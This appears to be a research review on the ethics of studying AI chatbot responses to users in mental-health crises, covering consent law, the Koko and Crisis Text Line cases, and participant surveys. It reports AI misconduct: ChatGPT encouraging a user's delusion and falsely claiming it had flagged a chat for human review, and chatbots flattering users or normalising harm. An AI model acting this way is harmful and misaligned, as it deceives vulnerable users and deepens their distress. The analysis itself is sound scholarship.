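Most privately funded American studies fall outside the Common Rule. However, the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds them, and an app sold as a treatment for depression may count as a device. States can also go further, as Maryland does by applying the Common Rule to all human research in the state.

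The British rule doesn't depend on how the research is funded. The Act covers private companies as well as hospitals. The HRA does not recognise university ethics committees as able to approve research under the Act, so a company could not avoid the rule by hiring a professor and using their university's committee. It could, however, call the work something other than research, because the Act's research sections apply only to research.

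The line between research and product improvement therefore matters more, and it is blurry. Comparing two versions of a button in one company's app produces little general knowledge. But a company that tests whether suicidal people respond better to a helpline number or a question is studying something general about people, even if it only wants to improve its own product. The Common Rule defines research by what an investigation is designed to do, and a plan not to publish doesn't settle that.

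OpenAI presented its October 2025 work on users in distress as an update to ChatGPT's default model. It reported a 65–80% drop in responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. This is a product measure because OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, but other developers could also learn from it.

If a company uses its own staff instead of academics, university policy, the last common reason for review, no longer applies. Even a study done with a university may not be reviewed. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them. Two researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell decided that its IRB didn't need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

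Some company studies have gone through ethics review. In 2017 Stanford's IRB approved a trial of Woebot, a company's therapy chatbot, with 70 students. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial, also with IRB approval, in which nearly 1,000 people who had agreed to take part used ChatGPT. For a companion study, OpenAI used automated tools to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions from people who were using the product and had not signed up for a study.

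### Koko and GPT-3

Koko is a nonprofit that lets people ask for emotional support online and receive short messages from other users. In October 2022 it tested a feature that let these helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. Helpers could send, edit or reject each draft.

In the Twitter thread *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris (2023) reported that helpers had used the feature for about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by people alone, and response times halved. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," Morris wrote.

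Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress and then told them. Morris denied this in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling and Then Realizes* (2023), saying that users learned about the bot when they joined and that each message included the words "written in collaboration with kokobot". In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said that the "people" in his thread were himself and his team.

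The accounts don't quite agree. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reports that Koko's leaders found users could often tell when a bot had written a reply, and disliked those replies once they knew. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* cites New Scientist's observation that users did not seem to be alerted beforehand. A label on the message may be honest, but the recipient sees it too late to decline the message.

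Morris also defended the lack of ethics review. He told Vice that everyone consents when they sign up and that Koko collected no names, email addresses or other identifying details. In his view, the feature added no risk, and a university version of the study would have counted as exempt.

Morris was probably right that Koko didn't legally need an IRB, because it was a private organisation running its own service. The comparison with a university is much weaker. Under the Common Rule, anyone an investigator interacts with to get information can be a human subject, even if they aren't named. The exemption for surveys doesn't cover changing the support that people receive. The exemption for harmless interventions comes closer, but it applies only to adults who agree in advance, and it is doubtful whether AI-drafted support is harmless to people in distress. Edwards's *Controversy erupts over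 non-consensual AI mental health experiment* also reports a former ethics board chair's objection that it was not up to Morris to decide whether a study is exempt.

Other critics cared less about the legal category. In *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns*, the bioethicist Art Caplan argued that people with mental health problems need clear consent, an independent review and a warning that the tool is experimental. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that companies testing unproven tools on vulnerable people should "overly disclose" what they are doing. Two researchers interviewed by Vice wanted people with lived experience to help develop such tools, not just use them anonymously.

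Morris conceded part of this, saying that whether work outside universities should go through an IRB was an important question and that he wanted the industry to discuss it. He had also published a result that a more cautious company would have kept private, so the backlash may have led others to disclose less.

Koko had run another experiment a few months earlier that is relevant to when to show a helpline. In August and September 2022, it recruited people aged 18 to 25 who had used crisis-related words on platforms such as Discord and Tumblr, according to Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023). It randomly gave them either a typical referral to a crisis line or a one-minute exercise with a chatbot. This time Koko worked with academic psychologists, and after consulting the IRB at Stony Brook University, they classed the study as not involving human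 subjects.

Participants had seen a privacy policy and terms of service stating that Koko could use their data for research. Critics objected that participants still didn't know they were in an experiment. Random assignment is the best way to find out which reply helps, but few suicidal people will read a consent form first. A fair compromise might be to tell people in one plain sentence, before assigning them, that Koko is comparing two kinds of help and that they can have the crisis line's number either way.

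### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, relied on the same kind of consent for a different purpose. Its trained volunteers answer people in crisis by text message. In 2018 it created Loris, a for-profit company that made software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. It gave Loris anonymised data from its crisis conversations. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris, which had promised it a share of the revenue. The two had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half.

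Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line's general counsel, Shawn Rodriguez, replied that the organisation obtained informed consent from every texter, because texters had to accept its terms of service and privacy policy before it matched them with a volunteer. Those documents described the data sharing. The organisation also stressed that it had removed anything that could identify a texter.

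danah boyd, a member of its board, gave a fuller defence in a blog post, *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. The service needed a stable income. Loris had also grown out of the idea that what the volunteers had learned could help more people get through hard conversations, which fitted the charity's mission.

Privacy researchers answered that people looking for help at their worst moment can't be expected to study terms of service. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, campaigned for Crisis Text Line to change its practices, and a member of the Federal Communications Commission urged it to stop sharing the data. On 31 January, three days after the report, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. It said Loris had not had access to any since early 2020. boyd wrote that sharing the data had been wrong.

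Anonymising the messages makes it less likely that someone will recognise a texter, but it doesn't change what the messages are used for. Someone might gladly let a crisis line use their messages to train its volunteers but object if they were used to improve a shop's complaints desk. The organisation was stricter with academics, who had to get ethics approval from their own universities before studying the conversations.

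### Logs, feedback buttons, forum posts and donated transcripts

Developers of AI assistants have records of far more crisis conversations than any text line does. Most users accept the terms when they open an account, perhaps months before a crisis and while they are well. They have the capacity to consent then, but they are agreeing to something vague, and few are picturing a conversation about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic let users of their consumer products choose whether the company may train models on their chats, but a person who is losing touch with reality is unlikely to go back and check that setting.

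Companies also read logs to keep users safe, which is easier to justify than training on them. OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but at first not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. Strict consent rules that kept staff from reading such chats would have protected privacy but made the problem harder to find.

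Pressing a feedback button is at least a deliberate act. Anthropic tests its models on real conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles, and which they shared anonymously through the feedback button in Claude. The users were talking to older models, which sometimes responded badly. Anthropic gives a newer model the conversation so far, as if it had written the earlier replies itself, and checks whether its next reply corrects any mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

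This test is valuable because invented conversations may miss how real ones go wrong. But a user who presses the button may still be in crisis, and may be thinking about one bad reply rather than how the whole transcript will be used. The results also depend on what Anthropic considers appropriate. The user presumably had an opinion about the reply, and a company that keeps their rating and comment could check whether its grading matches that opinion.

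Public forum posts involve the least consent. People who describe a suicide attempt on a forum, often under a pseudonym, have agreed to let strangers read about it, usually hoping that someone who has been through the same will answer. They may have written the post at the height of the crisis. The Common Rule exempts research that uses identifiable information if it is publicly available, so posters' expectations make little legal difference. Researchers have used such posts to study what people think of chatbots. Researchers can still protect posters by paraphrasing, since anyone can paste an exact quotation into a search engine and find the account behind it.

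Consent is clearest when someone donates a transcript after recovering. Allan Brooks spent about three weeks in May 2025 in a delusional episode that ChatGPT encouraged, telling him that the fate of the world was in his hands. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness and broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Brooks later let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyse the whole exchange, which ran to more than a million words. He was well again when he agreed, and he knew who would read the transcript and why. Adler published the results in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

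Brooks had first tried to give the conversation to OpenAI. When he asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. He then offered the full transcripts to OpenAI's support team, but got generic replies. One explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and another encouraged him to press thumbs-down on bad responses. Adler sympathises with support staff who face huge numbers of messages. Still, OpenAI didn't take up the offer, though it came from a volunteer with capacity, a complete record and a clear purpose.

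Donated transcripts can't replace the other sources, because they come only from people who survived, recovered and are willing to revisit what happened. But a company could easily invite more donations. It might ask a user a month or two after a crisis, once they have recovered, and let them remove passages about other people before sending the transcript.

### Health data under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies whether or not they call their work research. It gives special protection to data about a person's health, including mental health. If a user writes from their own account that they hear voices, the message is almost certainly health data.

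A company needs a specific legal ground to use such data. One is explicit consent, which requires more than accepting general terms. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. This may include a post on an open forum, but probably not one in a closed support group. It does not include what someone posts about a sister's psychosis. A third ground covers scientific research if EU or national law provides for it and there are safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these limits for AI development.

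The GDPR thus regulates some of what research law leaves companies free to do. But it doesn't generally require review by an ethics committee, or require anyone to check whether a user had capacity when they consented. In the United States, the main health privacy law applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and generally doesn't cover what someone tells a general-purpose chatbot.

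### Withdrawing from a trained model

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company may keep data used for research if erasing it would seriously impair that research.

How much withdrawal achieves depends on how the data have been used. If a company has used a conversation only to test a model, it can delete the conversation without changing the model, but it has to find the conversation first. Removing every link to the user's account protects the user, but they may then have no way to identify which conversation is theirs.

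Training is harder to undo. If the woman on the ward recovers and wants to withdraw her ten ratings, the company can delete them from its preference data in minutes. To remove their effect, it would have to retrain the reward model without them, then retrain the assistant with the new reward model. Few companies would pay for that, because her ratings are such a small part of the data that the new assistant would probably behave almost identically.

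The text of a conversation poses a greater risk than a rating, because models can memorise it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained people's names and contact details. A model could reproduce a rare and detailed account of a breakdown in the same way.

Researchers have looked for ways to remove a person's data from a model with less computation than full retraining. One is to divide the training data into, say, twenty parts and train a separate model on each. When someone withdraws, the company has to retrain only the model that used their data, but the combined system tends to be less accurate than a single model. Other methods adjust the finished model directly, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed all the effects of the data.

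Regulators can demand more than this. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If the training was unlawful, a regulator may order the developer to erase the data or even the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had built from users' pictures. These penalties are for companies that broke the rules, so they don't help someone who gave valid consent and later changed their mind.

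For that person, a deadline is more useful than an open-ended right. If the company waits before using the ratings, the consent form can give the last day to request their deletion. After that date, the company could still leave the ratings out of the next model it trains, but it should tell people plainly that it will not remove them from existing models.

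## Whether taking part does harm, and how a session is kept safe

Even where the rules allow a study with suicidal people, an ethics committee may refuse it for fear that the questions will prompt suicidal thoughts. In one survey, 65% of committee members worried that suicide research might raise participants' risk, according to *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 103 English general practitioners, a third of whom thought that asking about suicide could bring on thoughts of self-harm. If these fears were correct, an AI assistant would have good reason to show a helpline number and ask nothing.

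### Evidence on asking about suicide

Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers from 2001 to 2013 on whether asking people about suicide increases suicidal thoughts. None reported a statistically significant increase. In one of the larger studies, 1,172 high-school students filled in a questionnaire about suicide, while 1,170 others were asked no sensitive questions. Two days later, the first group was less distressed than the second. Some of the other papers are weaker evidence because their participants also received telephone counselling or a school prevention programme, which may explain why they improved.

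Later meta-analyses had similar results. DeCou and Schumann pooled 13 articles in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) and found no significant harm. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues pooled 18 studies in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (2018), with 13,192 participants by The Mental Elf's count. Suicidal thoughts fell very slightly, by 0.13 of a standard deviation, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower. But people often join such studies at a low point and would have improved anyway, so the questions may not have caused the fall.

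Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling only the eight studies that compared people who were asked the questions with people who weren't. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but wanted more well-run trials before firmly ruling out harm.

A trial can also miss a real effect. In one trial that Shaughnessy summarises, 28.0% of one group and 24.1% of the other felt at follow-up that life was not worth living. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial had only an 80% chance of detecting a rise in suicidal thoughts as large as 50%.

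Some people can get worse even when the average change is near zero. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions and relationships. The women's suicidality rose in 16.4% of 764 assessment sessions and fell in 17.5%. Dazzi and colleagues also describe interviews with 63 people who had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Afterwards, 57% felt better. Another 22% felt worse, mostly because the interview had reminded them of their difficulties or made them feel ashamed.

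*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a reply to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out that a particular participant will die by suicide after a study. This is also true of people who don't take part. An ethics committee can reasonably require a plan for such a participant, but not a guarantee that they won't die by suicide.

### Asking several times a day

In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* (Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues, 2023), 82 suicidal people answered questions on their phones four times a day for three weeks. Their mood ratings did not decline overall. Afterwards, 69% rated the experience as positive, but 22% said it had worsened their mood and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report these effects.

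The researchers urged participants to contact them immediately if the study was affecting their mood, and nobody did. Researchers therefore can't assume that a participant is fine just because they haven't said otherwise.

For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (2026), Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had answered phone surveys for about six months after leaving a psychiatric hospital. Some said that a survey prompt had set off suicidal thoughts or made them stronger. Three of the 16 attempted suicide during the study, but the researchers found no sign that the surveys had triggered a suicidal act. The interviewees came from a follow-up that only 27 of 76 participants took part in, so people who found the surveys hardest may be missing.

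These studies weaken one objection to an assistant asking about suicide, since participants answered the questions on a phone with no human present. But the phone only recorded their answers, while an assistant also replies, and a bad reply can do harm even after a harmless question.

### Hazards in psychosis and eating disorders

Kivelä and colleagues excluded people with psychotic disorders, bipolar disorder or severe substance dependence. Other studies offer some reassurance about these groups. Dazzi and colleagues cite a study in which repeatedly screening 719 outpatients with serious mental health problems did not increase suicide attempts. In a small study of people with bipolar disorder, 17 of 20 said that talking about suicide did not distress them. But people with psychosis or an eating disorder also face hazards other than questions about suicide.

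Someone with psychosis may take the study itself as proof that a delusion is true. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), Yoo, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 people with depression by video call and recorded their voices and screens. A woman on a ward who believes that strangers track her through her phone could see such recording as the surveillance she fears. Reading a chatbot reply that tells an invented user they really are being watched could also strengthen her belief. A researcher can print the replies, take notes by hand and use an example about a different belief. Afterwards, the researcher should tell her plainly which replies were wrong, without arguing about her own belief.

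Numbers and comparisons are especially risky for people with eating disorders. A participant may treat a weight or calorie count in an assistant's reply as a target, or try to be as ill as another participant describes having been. Researchers can remove the figures from the replies, avoid asking participants about their own weight, and see them one at a time. The developer still has to find out whether its assistant gives out such figures, but staff without an eating disorder can check that, and participants can judge the tone and the advice.

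Many researchers leave these groups out instead. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK. They excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder because losing touch with reality might make the results less reliable, a choice that protects the data more than participants.

### Reading one bad reply after another

In an interview, people mostly tell their own story, and the interviewer can slow down or change the subject. Participants in a rating session read material someone else has chosen, including some bad replies, because the developer would learn little from ratings of good replies alone. A participant may read several cold or dangerous replies in a row, all answering a message much like one they once wrote.

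Blades and colleagues' analysis covered exposure to suicide-related content as well as direct questions, so its results are somewhat reassuring. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* also cites a study in which images or words about self-injury barely affected participants' desire to die. But a chatbot's reply is more personal than a picture because it is addressed to someone in the rater's own position. These experiments also don't show whether it is safe to rate such replies for hours a day as a job.

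Before the interviews, Yoo and colleagues tested their chatbot's replies to many likely questions to make sure none were harmful. They also gave participants ready-made scenarios so that nobody had to start from their own worst experiences. Researchers running a rating study can't remove every bad reply, but they can remove those that encourage suicide or describe methods, because developers don't need survivors to tell them these are wrong. The researchers can also keep each set of replies short, mix good replies with bad ones and finish on a good one.

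### A session from start to finish

Screening should take place on the day of the session. The suicide researcher Kleiman found that about a third of people's ratings of their suicidal thinking differed by a full standard deviation from their ratings four to eight hours earlier. The wording of the questions matters too. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, a study of emergency departments, found that patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases after questions that invited a "no", and in 65% after questions that invited a "yes". Clinicians may have asked patients who seemed safer the questions that invited a "no", but wording such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?" is still easy to avoid.

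A high suicide risk score need not exclude someone from a study. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a panel of scientists, clinicians, lawyers and people with lived experience. Nineteen of 21 opposed excluding people only because their suicide risk was high. Most also opposed admitting only people who promised to call a hotline, since such conditions seemed to protect the institution more than the participant. However, the panel was considering studies that monitor people, and a study that shows participants upsetting replies has more reason to postpone a session.

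Before the session starts, the researcher explains what it can and cannot do for the participant. In *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) tells researchers to make clear that joining a study won't protect anyone from future suicidal behaviour. Participants also need to know whether to turn to the researchers or to their own clinicians for help.

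The two then agree on a stop signal that needs no explanation, such as turning over a card. Purohit and Heuer told people that they could skip any question or end the interview. When a participant in Yoo and colleagues' study became agitated while talking about family, the interviewer paused, checked whether they felt comfortable continuing and reminded them of the crisis services listed on the consent form.

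Participants should also choose their topics. Someone may be willing to rate replies about hearing voices but not about suicide. They may also prefer writing to talking. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025). The researchers chose writing because it carries less risk of a traumatic retelling, allows anonymity and makes it easier to leave, but it also means they can't see if a participant is in tears.

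A friend or a peer with similar experience can sit in or wait next door. The participant should choose this person, because some participants may not want a relative or ward staff to hear their answers.

Payment can discourage people from stopping when they want to. Ajmani and colleagues paid $50 for a survey that took about 45 minutes. Microsoft Research's *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI*, the information page for an hour-long survey of about 400 people, also offers $50, but only for completed surveys. Participants can take breaks and skip optional questions, but someone who becomes upset after 40 minutes must finish or lose the money. Spangenberg and colleagues paid a €20 bonus in each phase to people who answered more than 80% of the surveys, which rewarded them for answering even on bad days.

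Researchers who pay online participants need some defence against fake responses, but they can check the answers a person has given without requiring an answer to every question. Purohit and Heuer gave partial payment to anyone who stopped early. Paying the full amount once a genuine participant has started would remove the financial pressure to finish, and at $50 per person it would not cost a large company much.

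At the end of a session, the researcher should ask directly how the participant feels, then call the next day and perhaps a week later. Kivelä and colleagues phoned anyone who had not answered a survey for 72 hours. The calls were mainly to fix technical problems, but the researchers were ready to direct anyone in crisis to help.

### When a participant is in immediate danger

In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), a study of a chatbot that screens for depression, software scanned for words about self-harm or acute distress. If it found any, it interrupted the session with a prepared message and directed the person to a crisis service. Those words would come up constantly in a session about replies to suicidal users, so a human has to work out whether the participant is talking about the example or about themselves.

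Nock and colleagues' panel strongly agreed that researchers should contact a high-risk participant directly and respond to signs of imminent risk within 24 hours. The panel split evenly on whether to call 911 for a welfare check. Some members thought it should be the last option, partly because the police use force more often against people from racial minorities.

The case for promising to call emergency services is that a researcher who knows someone is about to attempt suicide may be the only person able to prevent it. A participant who wants to be left alone that night may feel differently a month later, as many of the young women with anorexia did about compulsory treatment. An honest consent form also has to state the limits of confidentiality, since a participant who believes everything is private will feel betrayed if an ambulance arrives.

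But the promise may keep away people whose views the developer most needs. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. People with such fears may refuse to join a study that could send the police to them, or may join and hide how they feel. The developer would then hear mostly from people who mind escalation least, and could wrongly conclude that most users welcome it.

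It isn't clear how often people hide their answers. Bentley, Millner and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts*, studied 434 adults and adolescents recruited during a hospital visit for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. After an automatic message about their high-risk answer, adolescents were more likely than adults to lower their rating below the threshold that triggered the message. They may have felt better or wanted to avoid a call. People were no less likely to complete surveys after an intervention. All of them had already agreed to take part, so the study can't show how many people decline to join because of a plan to intervene.

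Varadarajan and colleagues avoided the conflict by keeping no identifying information. They gave everyone a crisis line number at the start and let them leave at any time. Participants could be candid because nobody could be sent to their homes, even if one of them was about to attempt suicide. Nock and colleagues' panel considered automated referrals acceptable in anonymous studies.

A developer could use both methods, with an anonymous survey for people who fear escalation and face-to-face sessions for those who accept a limited promise. Nock and colleagues' panel wanted researchers to agree on a personal plan with each participant beforehand. The researcher might say, "If you tell me you are about to act, we'll talk first, then call your sister, and I'll call an ambulance only if that doesn't keep you safe." To find out whom the promise deters, the developer could randomly invite each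 potential participant to either an anonymous survey or the same survey with this plan, then compare who signs up and what they say about escalation.

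## Interviews, surveys and rankings, and what participants asked for

To find out what people think an assistant should do, researchers can let them try a chatbot, read their accounts of a past crisis, interview them, or ask them to rank a list of replies. Open questions bring up wishes the research team hadn't thought of, while a survey of a few hundred people gives a rough idea of how many share them.

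### Trying out a chatbot

For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo and colleagues built Zenny, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and had 17 participants with depression try it during interviews. Each participant took up to four everyday problems to Zenny, such as setting small goals, explaining depression to someone they trust or finding a new therapist, and could also ask it their own questions. An interviewer asked what they thought of the answers.

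The researchers concluded that participants valued useful information, emotional support, answers that fitted their situation, privacy, and proper handling of a crisis. Several complained that Zenny gave advice without enough information about them. It told a participant with fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain, to stay active. Another participant wanted help finding a therapist and thought Zenny should have first asked what she was looking for.

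These participants wanted to be asked questions before being given advice, but answering means sharing private information. One woman said she would ask a chatbot for general ways to cope with anxiety but wouldn't describe her traumatic experiences. Suicidal users may likewise give guarded answers when an assistant asks them several questions, if they worry about who will read what they write.

Participants had also encountered serious errors elsewhere. One woman with borderline personality disorder had asked ChatGPT how many people with the disorder die by suicide and got an answer of around 80%, which is far too high. She suspected that the figure was for suicide attempts rather than deaths.

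Yoo and colleagues left crises out of the scenarios to protect participants. Participants still worried about how chatbots would handle a crisis, but they had no crisis reply to judge. The most relevant comment came from a woman whose web searches about mental health had brought up pop-ups asking if she needed help. She found them "super annoying" and used a private browser window for such searches. If others react as she did, a help message that appears too readily may lead people to hide what they are looking for.

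### Writing about a real crisis

Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 adults through Mental Health America, a nonprofit, in May and June 2025. Each wrote about the most memorable time they had turned to a chatbot in a crisis, including what set off the crisis, why they chose AI, what they asked for and what they did next.

For 40% of them, the trigger was a relationship problem, such as a fight with family or a partner's infidelity. Another 28% had an existing condition that was getting worse, and 25% felt overwhelmed by life in general. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts. People most often used the chatbot to vent (44%), followed by asking for advice (19%).

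Afterwards, 60% took a step the researchers counted as positive. They tried a coping exercise (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend, relative or other peer (18%). Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one. One participant wrote that the repeated suggestion was frustrating, and went to sleep without calling.

This is weaker evidence against helplines than it may seem. Since so few participants were actively suicidal, many may not have thought a crisis line was meant for them. Even in a random sample of 53, no callers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis, so they were not rejecting it from experience. The sample also leaned towards people who like chatbots, as 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. People whom a chatbot had made worse may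 not have wanted to spend 45 minutes writing about it.

The researchers didn't ask for transcripts, which protected participants' privacy but left no way to check what the chatbot had written. A participant who remembers being told "just call a helpline" may have forgotten two sympathetic paragraphs before it.

Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and ten of them advocates for groups such as young people or people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experts stressed contact with other people. Drawing on both the experts and the 53 participants, the researchers recommend "bridge conversations", in which the assistant helps the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. They note that this may not suit someone who needs help immediately. Much of the detail came from the experts rather than the participants, so a developer that adopts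 the recommendation is still relying partly on professional judgement.

### Interviewing regular users

Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK, most of whom had depression or anxiety. Sixteen of them used a chatbot for support at least once a day. The participants liked that chatbots were always available, didn't judge them and let them type at their own pace.

Nine participants said a chatbot was not enough in a crisis. One woman said that if she were actively suicidal, she would need a human and would phone her doctor. Another said she wouldn't use AI if she were in despair. They wanted safeguards and clear routes to human help, but not a ban on talking to chatbots about mental health. One participant told ChatGPT she was really low, and found it "very helpful" when the chatbot told her to call her doctor. Another missed the structured questions a doctor would ask, and said ChatGPT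 "goes in kind of blind".

These answers seem to conflict with those of Ajmani and colleagues' participants, who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis and were mostly glad they had. This is probably because many of Purohit and Heuer's participants were imagining a crisis rather than remembering one. The woman who said she would phone her doctor had started using AI because she faced a wait of about four months for support. People may not do in a crisis what they expect to do, particularly at night or when they have already been turned away.

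Twenty interviews also can't show how common a view is. Purohit and Heuer don't report how many participants had ever been suicidal, so readers can't tell whether participants with that experience disagreed with the others.

### From forum posts to a survey

Varadarajan and colleagues combined open-ended accounts with quantitative data. They used software to search 3.3 million Reddit posts and found 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI use and severe distress. They then read 230 posts closely and sorted what people described into 27 themes, such as not wanting to burden others or finding the AI too agreeable. Because the coders often disagreed about which theme a passage belonged to, the researchers used the themes as a source of survey questions rather than as a basis for counts.

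The survey included 202 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. About half (51.5%) had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves in the past year, and about one in ten had stayed overnight in hospital for a mental health problem.

Most participants (71.3%) were also seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, while 15.3% had gone without any professional help for a year. The sample therefore includes few people who avoid services altogether, whose views on escalation developers particularly need. Everyone was also well enough to complete a paid online survey.

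The most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many had someone and chose not to tell them. About half gave an interpersonal reason like this as their most important one, compared with 18.8% who named the cost or slowness of professional help. When an assistant refers users with interpersonal reasons to another person, they again face the concerns they turned to AI to avoid.

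### Honesty, warmth and flattery

Participants rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's emotional support on a scale from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations had the highest average, 4.46, and emotional warmth had the lowest, 3.99. The other five were openness about the limits of privacy, practical guidance, respectful pushback, noticing a crisis, and asking what kind of help the person wants.

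Warmth still mattered a great deal to respondents. They rated each quality separately, so they didn't have to choose between warmth and honesty, and the highest- and lowest-rated qualities were less than half a point apart. Of those who had received warm, appropriately validating replies, 81.5% said an AI should reply that way. Respondents seem to have wanted kindness, but they didn't want an assistant to hide things from them to be kind.

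The same pattern appears in participants' views on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Participants reported which of fifteen behaviours they had encountered, and then whether an AI should behave that way. The percentages in the last two columns cover only people who had encountered the behaviour, because only they were asked the second question.

| Behaviour | Had met it | Of those, said an AI should do it | Of those, said it should not |
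|---|---|---|---|
| Helped organise thoughts | 96.5% | 87.1% | 0.5% |
| Suggested professional or crisis support | 89.1% | 80.3% | 1.7% |
| Promised confidentiality | 47.5% | 69.9% | 12.9% |
| Acted like a human therapist | 83.7% | 33.9% | 19.4% |
| Gave generic or repetitive responses | 81.2% | 8.1% | 64.4% |
| Agreed with everything or told me what I wanted to hear | 73.8% | 6.8% | 68.5% |
| Encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour | 28.2% | 14.5% | 74.5% |

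The remaining participants in each row said that it depends on the situation. (For professional or crisis support, the paper's main text gives 97.9% approval, which doesn't match its own detailed results.)

Sycophancy also had the strongest link to bad outcomes, such as feeling worse or more alone after a conversation. The correlation was moderate (0.39) and doesn't show which came first. People who felt worse may have looked back on the same replies more critically.

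The wording of the question contributed to the rejection, because it described an AI that agreed "even when I needed a more honest response", which few people would defend. Someone who compares two replies without being told that one is flattery may still pick the flattering one. The survey shows that people don't endorse sycophancy they recognise, which is a reason to be careful with ratings from people who may not have recognised it.

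Two of the wishes conflict. Most people whose chatbot had promised confidentiality thought it should make that promise, but participants also rated openness about the limits of privacy second among the seven qualities. A company may store conversations and sometimes have staff read them, so an assistant that promises confidentiality is often making a false promise. The developer can satisfy both wishes only by storing less of what users say and letting fewer people read it.

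The dislike of generic replies is relevant to helplines because a stock message with a phone number is very generic. But 80.3% of those who had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support approved of it. Together, the answers suggest that people object less to a referral than to one that doesn't address what they wrote.

### Ranking six replies to a suicide disclosure

Varadarajan and colleagues then asked participants to imagine that someone tells a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it," and to rank six replies from most to least appropriate. The researchers divided the replies into two groups of three.

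| Reply | Group |
|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources immediately, before continuing the conversation | Resources or handoff |
| Acknowledge the user, then show standard crisis resources | Resources or handoff |
| Immediately connect the user to a human | Resources or handoff |
| Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give more tailored resources or next steps | Engagement |
| Ask what kind of help the user wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options | Engagement |
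| Keep talking, and mention resources only on request or once the person is clearly in immediate danger | Engagement |

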